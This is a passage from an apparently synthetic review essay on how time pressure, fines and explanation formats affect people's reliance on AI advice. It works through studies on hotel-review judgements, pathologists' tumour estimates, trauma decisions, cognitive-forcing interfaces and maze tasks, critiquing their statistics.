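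Eight reviews per condition is very few for measures like these. The AI was right on four and wrong on four, and first answers were little better than chance, so each score is usually based on about two reviews. Many participants could therefore score only 0%, 50% or 100%. The averages over a hundred people are steadier but still noisy.

### Results by pressure and explanation

This compares the scores under each kind of pressure with the same group's baseline scores. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

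| Explanation | Fine: relative AI reliance | Fine: relative self-reliance | Time limit: relative AI reliance | Time limit: relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | 6% lower | Little change | Lower |
| Highlighted words | Higher | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Written text | 5% lower | 8% lower* | Lower* | Lower* |

At baseline, the written text did best on both measures. Relative AI reliance was lower with highlighted words than with no explanation, although Schemmer and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar interface and similar participants. If an explanation's effect can reverse between two such similar experiments, we can't safely assume it will hold for a missile crew.

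The written text lost its advantage in relative AI reliance under pressure. With the fine, its score dropped to about the level of no explanation, and with the time limit it dropped to that of highlighted words. But when Haduong and Smith compared the three groups overall, the group with the written text was still the most accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that pressure changes the ranking. A designer who had tested only at baseline would probably still have picked the best explanation of the three, but would have expected too much from it. The size of that overestimate is hard to judge because the paper prints identical accuracy figures for all three groups, which must be a mistake if one group was significantly more accurate.

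With the time limit, participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 at baseline. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse results to rushing. They suggest that slowing people down would help, since participants left a third of the allowed time unused.

People may have had less time to spare than the average suggests. At a fairly ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the longest reviews take 30 seconds to read, and a 50-word explanation adds about 12 more. If the limit covered the whole task, people with a long review and a written explanation could not have read everything carefully and still earned the bonus. That would explain why the clearest losses under the time limit were in the group with the most to read. Nobody has tested this by giving people texts of different lengths under the same limit.

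Haduong and Smith also think the time limit made people rely more on the AI. Some participants described doing this, and one admitted to just going along with the AI's decision on the timed reviews. If people in general had followed the AI more, however, relative AI reliance would have risen, but it fell in both groups that saw explanations. The better reading is that people in a hurry became less able to tell when to change their minds.

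Relative self-reliance fell under the time limit, most clearly with written text. This also counts against the idea that hurried people keep whichever answer they already have, which would have made self-reliance rise. Here too, though, the limit may have rushed the first answer as well as the second.

### What the statistics support

Only three of the changes in the table are statistically significant, all in the group with written text. The time limit lowered relative AI reliance (p = 0.028) and relative self-reliance (p = 0.009), and the fine lowered relative self-reliance (p = 0.016). Haduong and Smith adjusted these p-values for multiple comparisons. The other changes may be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of the fine for people who saw highlighted words.

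Haduong and Smith's regressions estimate the effects of pressure and explanation separately and leave out the interaction between them, so these results also don't establish that pressure harms written text more than it harms the other explanations.

The regressions treat the baseline, the fine and the time limit as three steps on one scale, with a single coefficient for pressure. By this estimate, more pressure meant lower relative self-reliance and lower accuracy, with no clear effect on relative AI reliance. But the estimate would be much the same if only the time limit had caused these declines, so it can't confirm a separate effect of either the fine or the time limit.

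Even the result for relative self-reliance is borderline. Haduong and Smith call an effect credible if its 97% interval excludes zero, but the bounds they print fit a 94% interval. On a rough calculation, a true 97% interval would just include zero for relative self-reliance, though not for accuracy. Their earlier regressions, which used the scores instead of their logarithms, gave a firmer result. Relative self-reliance fell by about four percentage points per step of pressure (p < 0.001), and accuracy fell by less than two.

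The three explanations also share a single negative coefficient, which Haduong and Smith report as an association between explanations and lower self-reliance. Yet the written text did better in their own pairwise tests. The coefficient's sign probably depends on how they numbered the groups, so the pairwise tests are the better guide.

The time limit may also have done more harm than the averages show. Every participant worked under all three kinds of pressure, so a carry-over like the one in the alien clinic could have hidden some of the harm.

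### From "improves" to "influences"

In the title of the paper's first version, from October 2024, Haduong and Smith claimed that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. In later titles, they claimed only that pressure influences it. In the third version, from August 2025, they hypothesized that people who stood to lose money would use advice more appropriately, but they rejected this hypothesis and reported no consistent benefits from pressure.

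The evidence changed as well as the wording. ChatGPT wrote the explanations in January 2025, three months after the paper's first version came out, so the results for written text must be new. They include every significant effect of pressure in the pairwise tests, all of them harmful. The paper's original title states a conclusion that its authors have since dropped, so citing it by that title repeats the old conclusion.

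### Eighty cents as a substitute for high stakes

The fine made people try harder but hardly improved their decisions. They spent 40% longer on their first judgement than at baseline and 10% longer considering the advice. The paper also gives about 30 seconds per review for both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an increase that large. Two participants said they were determined not to lose their bonus.

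The task itself may be the reason. When people can barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones, an extra ten seconds of looking won't reveal much, and several participants admitted they were guessing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) found that a larger bonus did reduce overreliance. Its premise is that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain by being right. If so, higher stakes should help mainly when an overseer can find the AI's mistake with more effort. Haduong and Smith likewise call for experiments on tasks that people can do better than chance.

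Haduong and Smith's fine was also small. Between a right and a wrong answer lay $1.30, compared with $0.50 at baseline, and participants earned $33 an hour on average, so a mistake cost the equivalent of about two and a half minutes' pay. To break even under the fine, a person had to get 62% right. At the usual 55%, they would have lost about 70 cents over eight reviews. Haduong and Smith also guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour and topped up the pay of those who fell short, which capped what anyone could lose. (An ethics board would be unlikely to approve an experiment that left participants seriously out of pocket.)

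It is hard to tell how the fine felt to participants, because the two questionnaires Haduong and Smith used to measure attitudes to risk gave conflicting results. One classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, and the other classed 70% as risk-averse.

Most experiments of this kind do not fine participants. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI. In 41 of them, the researchers mentioned only a base payment, with no bonus for doing well. Kaur and colleagues point out that pay can replace the stakes of the decision crowdworkers are supposed to be making as their main motive. They also found that researchers seldom explain how they chose the amount.

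A larger sum would imitate high stakes better, but participants who misjudge a review would still lose only their own money, whereas an overseer's mistake mostly harms other people. The fine was also the same for both types of mistake. The Patriot crew had to weigh the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft against the very different risk of failing to stop a real missile. Researchers could easily imitate this difference by fining one type of mistake more than the other.

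Nobody in Haduong and Smith's experiment faced the fine and the time limit together. An overseer with a minute to answer and lives at risk faces both kinds of pressure, and their effects may not simply add up. The fine slowed people down and the time limit sped them up. Together, the two effects might cancel out, or people might want to check more carefully but not have time.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found that people are more open to AI advice when the stakes are low, and that they generally prefer a human adviser when they have to act on the advice. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily overseers would accept an AI's recommendation when the stakes are real. This evidence is indirect, because consumers can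 choose a person instead, while an overseer with a minute to answer often has nobody else to ask.

### Responsibility for the decision

An overseer may also have to answer for the decision afterwards, which a crowdworker never does. Haduong and Smith cite Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023), *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, as evidence that the pressure of responsibility leads people to use AI advice less appropriately, and describe the study as a survey of managers. According to its abstract, however, it was an experiment in which 806 people considered a medical or a financial decision, rated how responsible a human and an algorithmic adviser would be, and chose between them.

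Participants saw the human adviser as more responsible than the algorithm, and this made them more likely to choose the human. Gazit and colleagues think people want an adviser who can share the blame if things go wrong. The researchers also made it harder for some participants to pass responsibility on. This changed how responsible the human adviser seemed but not how responsible the algorithm seemed, which suggests that people had not expected to share much blame with an algorithm.

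The experiment measured which adviser people chose, so it can't show whether responsibility makes them better or worse at spotting bad advice. The decisions were also imaginary, and poor ones had no consequences. The experiment does suggest that an overseer who gets advice only from an AI may feel more alone with the decision than one who can consult a colleague. The cadets at the Belgian military academy felt slightly less responsible when an AI advised them than when they had no adviser at all. That is a different comparison, so both findings can be true.

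Whether responsibility matters may also depend on what the decision is about. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which managers' sense of responsibility differed between working with an AI and working with a person only when the scenario involved a breach of ethical norms. Judging hotel reviews for 50 cents each is morally neutral, so an experiment like Haduong and Smith's could miss an effect of responsibility however large the bonus. To include responsibility, researchers could tell participants that their mistakes will cost someone else money, or that they will have to justify their answers to another person.

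## Pathologists estimating tumour cells under a timer

The people in Haduong and Smith's experiment could barely tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, but an overseer will usually have training and experience. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested how experts respond to a deadline. Their 28 participants all work with tissue samples professionally. Twenty-five are pathologists, and more than half of the group have over 15 years' experience. They did a routine task from their own field, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. Half the time, they worked against a timer.

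The team has published three papers on this, all based on the same experiment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines whether experts favour advice that agrees with them, and *Stuck on Suggestions* extends the analysis in the paper on automation bias. In all three, 31 people began the experiment and 28 finished. Participants' ages, jobs and years of experience match in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and *Stuck on Suggestions*, and both 2024 papers report the same test result for reliance on the AI. The papers therefore count as one experiment with 28 people, and agreement between them is not replication.

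### Twenty images, twice

Participants estimated the tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in an image that are tumour cells. Pathologists do this by eye because counting takes too long. A genetic test needs enough tumour DNA in the sample to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

Every participant estimated the tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with the AI. The AI was a real cell detector trained on breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the study's images and made large errors on many of the others, so participants saw the kind of mistakes a real system makes.

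In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown. After 7.5 seconds, the interface blurred the image and the AI's output. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, but without a clear view of either. This timer is stricter than the one in the alien clinic.

The AI explained its estimate by showing, as examples, the tumour cell and the non-tumour cell it had identified with the most confidence. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked every cell it had detected. An expert could use the dots to spot misclassified cells, although ten seconds leaves little time for that. The advice always came with this explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation helped or whether the timer made it less useful.

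### Accuracy with and without the AI

These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI significantly reduced the average error. Experts who had the AI's advice were more accurate under the timer than experts who worked alone without a time limit. If that holds elsewhere, advice can be worth giving under a deadline even if it sometimes misleads people.

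Part of the improvement may have come from practice, however, because everyone worked on the same images twice, first alone and then with the AI. The two-week gap was meant to make people forget their earlier answers, but a group that repeated the task without the AI would have been a better safeguard.

Unaided estimates were 1.7 points worse with the timer. The evidence for this effect is thin, because it is significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in one direction (p = 0.045). A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. With the AI, the timer added only half a point of error. The difference between these two increases could easily be chance (p = 0.46), so it is weak evidence that advice protects people from the effects of hurrying.

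### How far people moved towards the advice

An estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 allows a finer measure of reliance than a yes-or-no answer does. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's own estimate to the advice that the person moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the final estimate is 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. To keep scores between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that ignores direction:

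Reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance remaining to the advice)

The two measures agree as long as the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. They differ when it doesn't, as in the last row here, where the first estimate is again 40% and the AI's is 60%:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
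| 35% | −0.25 | 0.17 |

According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, average reliance was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This is a small change, which moves the final estimate by about 1.2 points when the AI's and the expert's estimates differ by 20 points.

The increase fits the idea that hurried people keep whichever answer they already have. Participants had given their own estimates two weeks earlier, but in the second round they saw the AI's number together with the image, so in practice they got the advice first. People in the alien clinic who got advice first also relied more on the AI when they were timed.

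Another possible explanation is that hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, which could raise measured reliance under a timer without anyone relying more on the AI. Pathologists who look at the same image twice often give different estimates, with or without an AI. Suppose someone says 40% in the first round, ignores the AI's 60% in the second and happens to say 45%. The formula still gives a reliance of 0.25. Repeating the task without the AI, timed and untimed, would show how much of the score comes from this variation.

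### Anchoring

To measure anchoring, the pull of a number one has already seen, *Stuck on Suggestions* fits a model that predicts each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate:

Final estimate = constant + a × first estimate + b × AI's estimate

Without the timer, the weight on the expert's own estimate (a) was 0.57 and the weight on the AI's estimate (b) was 0.41. A positive b counts as anchoring on the AI. With the timer, a was 0.50 and b was 0.48, so the AI's estimate had almost as much weight as the expert's own.

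This may not be a bias, because moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way on average, which is usually too little. b can also be positive without any influence from the AI, because a fresh estimate from the image and the AI's estimate both tend towards the true percentage.

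More importantly, experts moved further towards good advice than towards bad advice. b was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The direction of this difference is encouraging, but random variation between the two rounds exaggerates its size, because a second look is likely to correct some of the error in the first.

The published analysis doesn't compare these cases with and without the timer. That comparison would be the most useful for choosing how to support an overseer, because Haduong and Smith's results suggest that people in a hurry get worse at telling good advice from bad. The team has published the participants' data, so someone could still make the comparison.

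### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Rosbach and colleagues used 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing, as a dividing line. They counted a case as automation bias only if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the line and both the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were on the wrong side.

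This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%). In 29 others, the AI was right and the expert moved from the wrong side of the cutoff to the correct one. So although the AI reduced the average error, following it across the cutoff made slightly more classifications wrong than it corrected. The difference of nine could easily be chance, but it shows that advice can improve estimates on average without improving the decisions that depend on them.

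Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may not be the main problem, since experts seldom went from right to wrong by following the AI. But the 7% is a share of all aided estimates, so overreliance as a share of the cases with wrong advice must be higher. For example, if the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 150 cases (an invented figure), experts would have given way in 25% of them.

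Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the timer, but the timer may have made the resulting errors larger. The average error in these cases was 19 points without the timer and 28 with it. Suppose the true percentage is 15%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 50%. Final estimates of 30% and 40% would both count as automation bias, but the second is much further from the truth. The nine-point increase could well be chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation puts the standard error of the increase at about six points.

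Many deference queries need a yes-or-no answer. For those, only the frequency of switching between yes and no matters, and the timer did not change it in this experiment.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. It matters for oversight because people who make the same mistake as the AI may take the agreement as proof that they are right. Rosbach and colleagues looked for it in 216 cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five points.

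Rosbach and colleagues found that experts' final estimates were closer to the AI's when their first estimates had been closer to it. The slope was 0.61, meaning that each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's came with another 0.61 points between the final estimate and the AI's. The slope was 0.56 with the timer and 0.65 without it. They conclude that time pressure reduced confirmation bias.

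But the same pattern appears if people have no preference for advice that agrees with them. If w is the weight of advice, then

Distance from final estimate to advice = (1 − w) × distance from first estimate to advice

Someone who always moves 35% of the way to the advice, whether it is near or far, produces a slope of 0.65, and moving 44% of the way produces a slope of 0.56. The drop in the slope is therefore what one would expect if the timer just made people rely more on the AI, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

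Rosbach and colleagues recognise that a fixed weight could produce a slope like this, so they also compared advice within 15 points of the expert's first estimate with advice further away. The AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.60 when it was close and 0.43 when it was far. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, but the coefficient for close advice is very uncertain (standard error 0.17), so the two may not differ. They didn't repeat this comparison with and without the timer, so we can't tell from the experiment how time pressure affects confirmation bias.

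Experts also felt more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own mistaken one. They rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the AI's estimate was further away. An overseer who shares the system's mistake would probably get the same false reassurance.

### Experience and realism

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up across four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Lower reliance helps only when the AI is wrong, and the analysis doesn't test whether experience makes people less sensitive to the timer.

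The team point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. The experiment's countdown makes it less like pathology but more like a deference query, which may well have one too. In other respects, the experiment is much less like a deference query. Participants judged 20 similar images in each round, so the task was neither rare nor single-shot. They were unpaid volunteers, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

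### Trauma doctors and radiologists

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment that comes closer to an emergency. Thirty-five surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians heard reports on 12 injured children, based on real cases. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide what treatment the child needed, such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

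They had no help in some cases. In others, a display collected the findings as the speaker gave them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the same display added a recommendation at the end, which was right nine times out of twelve. The display served as an explanation because it showed which facts the recommendation depended on.

With both the display and the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no help. With the display alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a statistically significant increase. But the difference between the two kinds of help wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

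In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Some of the benefit also seems to have preceded the recommendations. Among answers that clinicians chose during the report and then kept, 64% were right when a recommendation was due later and 55% when none was, although the displays were identical until the report ended. The 64% excludes answers that clinicians corrected after seeing a recommendation, which raises it a little, but there were only 16 such corrections.

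Clinicians saw 71 wrong recommendations and gave the same wrong answer in 34 of those cases, an overreliance rate of 48%. But in 26 of the 34, they had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared, and they switched to it in only two.

All participants faced the time limit, so the study can't show how the deadline affected them. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compared advice with and without an explanation, but its time limit was loose. Each of the 113 radiologists had 35 minutes to check 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. That allows 42 seconds per image, and they took about 11. All of them saw an AI score, and some also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas behind the score.

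The heatmap raised the radiologists' accuracy from 79% to 84%, averaged over images with and without lesions, by making them more willing to accept correct advice. They also accepted more wrong advice, 49% compared with 42% without the heatmap. In a parallel experiment, factory workers checked electronic products for defects, and the heatmap reduced the share of wrong advice they accepted from 14% to 3%. This is probably because the workers also had a picture of a faultless product and could quickly compare the highlighted spot with it. Radiologists have to interpret the highlighted area, which takes more skill and, under a real deadline, might take more time than they have.

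None of these expert studies varied both the deadline and the explanation, so they can't show whether a deadline changes which explanation works best. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* gives some reason to suspect that it could. In that study, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with explanations in different formats, including decision trees, flowcharts and highlighted text. The format had no detectable effect on accuracy but was linked to how long they took, which would matter under a deadline.

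## Interfaces that make people think before accepting advice

An explanation helps only if the overseer reads it and checks the recommendation against it, and often people seem not to. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which people accepted wrong advice despite an explanation, and did worse in those cases than they would have done alone. Checking every explanation takes effort, so Buçinca and her co-authors suspect that people rely instead on a general impression of how good the AI is. An explanation could then do harm, because people may take its mere presence as a sign of competence without studying what it says.

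### Learning as a sign of engagement

Researchers can't easily observe whether someone has thought about an explanation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) looked for indirect evidence by testing whether participants learned anything from the AI's advice, since people who think about new information tend to remember some of it.

Participants saw pairs of meals and had to say which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight facts, in mixed order. The first question on a fact tested what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

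Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each with a different form of AI help:

- 251 people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they answered.
- 268 people saw both only after a first answer, which they could then change.
- 221 people saw the explanation without a recommendation. A replication followed with 300 more. (The paper also gives 270, but its breakdowns by sex and recruitment site add up to 300.)

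Everyone also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also got the explanation.

The score for learning is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieves. Someone who rises from 50% correct to 75% has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. These are the averages:

| Form of AI help | Learning with AI help | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when told right or wrong, with an explanation |
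|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation first | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first answer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers when they had it. But only the explanation on its own taught them significantly more than being told "correct" or "not quite", and this result held in the replication. People who have a recommendation can follow it and skip the explanation, whereas those with only the explanation have to work out which meal it supports.

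People who got only the explanation learned about as much as people who also got the right answer. This is encouraging for overseers, who may never find out whether they were right.

The AI in these experiments never made a mistake, though participants were told it might, so we can't tell from the results whether leaving out the recommendation protects people from bad advice. The answer was also easy to infer from the explanation, since anyone who read that avocados are fatty only had to find the avocado. An explanation of why a radar track resembles a missile wouldn't make the right decision as obvious. The screen design may also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when there was no recommendation and to the recommended meal when there was one.

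Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. They suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people stick to their own judgement, without making them think harder about what the AI tells them. If so, answering first should also make people reject more good advice.

### Three ways to interrupt a quick decision

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors interrupt their own snap judgements with checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a rule of excluding at least one alternative. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. Their participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would remove the right ingredient about 10% of the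 time and get the whole answer right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. Participants could notice this by comparing its list with the photograph.

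The experiment included three forcing designs:

- Advice on request: participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- Advice second: the same arrangement as in the alien clinic.
- A wait: for 30 seconds, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.

Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation at once, one of them with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. Some participants had no AI. Each person worked with two different designs, and the analysis covers 199 people. The figures here are for choosing the ingredient to remove:

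| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on the same questions, so wrong advice still greatly reduced accuracy even when people had to wait or answer first.

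The effect was smaller for whole answers, which required both ingredients to be right. When the advice was wrong, correct answers rose from 3% to 9% and overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, though the fall in overreliance could be due to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. There is therefore no good evidence here that the 30-second wait achieves more than a button that takes one click, which matters under a deadline. But the main result pools all three designs, so it doesn't establish that each works by itself.

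### The good advice that people reject

Forcing helped on the questions where the AI was wrong, yet accuracy over all questions hardly moved. People must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the published averages gives the size of the loss. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so

Overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy when the AI is right + 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong

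With the ordinary designs, accuracy was 56% overall and 8% when the AI's advice was wrong, which implies 72% when the advice was right. With the forcing designs, accuracy was 57% overall and 27% when the advice was wrong, which implies 67% when it was right. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice in this experiment.

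Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If q is the share of wrong advice and people behave the same whatever q is, forcing changes overall accuracy by

19 × q − 5 × (1 − q) points

Forcing people to think first makes no difference when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. It loses nearly three points when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and gains seven when the AI is wrong 50% of the time. The AI's error rate is probably high on deference queries, so forcing suits them better than everyday advice. These figures come from rounded averages and one task about food, so the 21% is only an illustration.

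The formula also counts every mistake equally, so a designer who wants above all to avoid one fatal kind may accept lower accuracy.

### Who benefits, and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that helped them most. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also gave them lower ratings for trust (3.72 compared with 3.91) and for how much they wanted to use the system (3.62 compared with 3.78), but these two differences were not significant.

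The evidence for a trade-off between popularity and performance is mostly correlational. When the AI was wrong, the people who did best tended to trust it and want it least. That could be because effective designs are annoying, or because people who have just caught an AI making a mistake have good reason to trust it less.

The experiment also measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half, though the smaller increase could be chance. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, the two halves gained almost equally (8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half, 9% to 26% in the lower). So it isn't clear that forcing helped one half more than the other.

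The experiment with explanations alone provides firmer evidence. Gajos and Mamykina compared the two halves directly and found that people who enjoy thinking learned more (0.39 versus 0.26, p = 0.02). When people heard only whether they were right, the two halves learned about equally. People already inclined to think seem to benefit most from leaving out the recommendation.

The half of participants who more enjoy thinking also trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones and were less keen to use them. The other half rated both about the same. An organisation that asks its most thoughtful operators which interface they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

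### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues suppose that people weigh the effort of checking against the gain from being right. If so, ignoring an explanation can be a reasonable choice, though an unfortunate one. Their account also includes the effort of doing the task alone.

They tested this with mazes. The AI named one of four exits as the way out and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, while others got the same route as written steps ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

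The drawn route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, but made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized ones. The written steps didn't help at any maze size. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), checking the steps was as hard as solving the maze unaided.

One version of the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the group was small and the interface needed information about exactly where the AI went wrong. A real system with that information would presumably have avoided the mistake. The plain drawn route doesn't need it, because participants have to notice the wall themselves.

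The researchers also measured how much people valued explanations by letting them choose between full pay with only the recommendation and lower pay with an explanation as well. People gave up about 19 more credits out of 100, or roughly two cents, for the drawn route than for the written steps.

One simple way to put the account in symbols is that a person checks an explanation when

C < D and C < p × L

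Here C is the effort of checking the advice, D is the effort of doing the task without the explanation, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and L is the loss from accepting wrong advice. In small mazes, D is low, so a drawn route saves little effort. With written steps, C is high. A bigger bonus raises L, and overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents.

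This version assumes that checking always exposes a mistake. If checking exposes only a share d of mistakes, the second condition becomes C < d × p × L, and even a short explanation may not be worth reading if it helps people catch few mistakes.

### Adding a deadline to the inequality

Effort and time are different limits. People can decide to make more effort when a lot is at stake, but they can't decide to have more time. A deadline therefore adds a separate condition:

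t ≤ T

where t is the time that checking takes and T is the time left once the overseer has read the query.

In an invented example, checking an explanation takes 40 seconds and working out the answer from scratch takes 150 seconds. If we measure effort in seconds, C is 40 and D is 150. The advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, and accepting wrong advice is as bad as 1,000 seconds of work, so p × L is 200.

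Checking costs 40, which is less than both 150 and 200, and it fits easily into the three minutes available, so every condition holds. The overseer reads the explanation and catches any mistake.

With 30 seconds available, the trade-offs are the same, but the overseer doesn't have time for 40 seconds of checking or 150 seconds of independent work. They have to accept or reject the recommendation without checking it or reading the explanation. Making the loss ten times as large raises p × L to 2,000 but doesn't change this, because the explanation still takes 40 seconds.

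Now add a second explanation that takes ten seconds to check but exposes only 60% of the AI's mistakes, while the 40-second one exposes 90%. Assume that the overseer accepts the advice unless the explanation exposes a mistake. The table gives the share of all queries in which the overseer ends up accepting wrong advice:

| Explanation | Three minutes | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds to check, exposes 90% of mistakes | 2% | 20% |
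| 10 seconds to check, exposes 60% of mistakes | 8% | 8% |

The deadline changes the ranking. Real overseers would probably skim the long explanation and catch a few mistakes, so the ranking would reverse less completely than it does here. But skimming is also risky if overseers are reassured just by seeing an explanation.

The five maze studies varied difficulty and pay but not the time available, so extending their results to urgent decisions is an untested inference. It suggests that an overseer needs explanations that take much less time to check than the decision takes to make. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers don't have many of those and said, "Maybe we need to build some."

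### A first answer that increased overreliance

Asking people to answer before they see the advice is probably the best-known way to make them think first, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which this order improved the joint performance of people and AI, but describes the effect of the order as unclear. In a later experiment, answering first made overreliance worse.

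Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office. The 298 participants who finished all saw data on the same 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI also made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction. Within each half, some saw the prediction alone, and others also saw the three facts about the student that best fitted it. Participants didn't learn how many answers they had got right until the end.

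The paper's abstract reports no evidence that a first answer reduces overreliance, but people who answered first actually accepted significantly more wrong advice (p = 0.001). Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice by an estimated factor of about 1.6, which would raise a person's acceptance rate from 40% to about 51%. Showing the three facts had no significant effect on overreliance.

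Spillner and her co-authors point out that bored participants would have done the opposite and stuck to their first answers, since that takes the least effort. The participants in the study instead seemed more open to the AI's view after forming their own.

The results may differ from those of the meal experiment because of what people could see. An ingredient missing from the AI's list is visible in the photograph, so a person who has already spotted it has good reason to stick with their answer. A table of grades doesn't show that a particular student will do differently than the grades suggest. Making a judgement first may protect people only when it gives them evidence against the advice, rather than just a different opinion. Nobody has tested this directly.

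There are reasons to be cautious about this result. There were only four wrong predictions, the same for everyone, so something peculiar to those four students could have produced much of the effect. Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fogliato and others in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In the alien clinic, giving people advice after they had answered reduced overreliance when they were working against timers.

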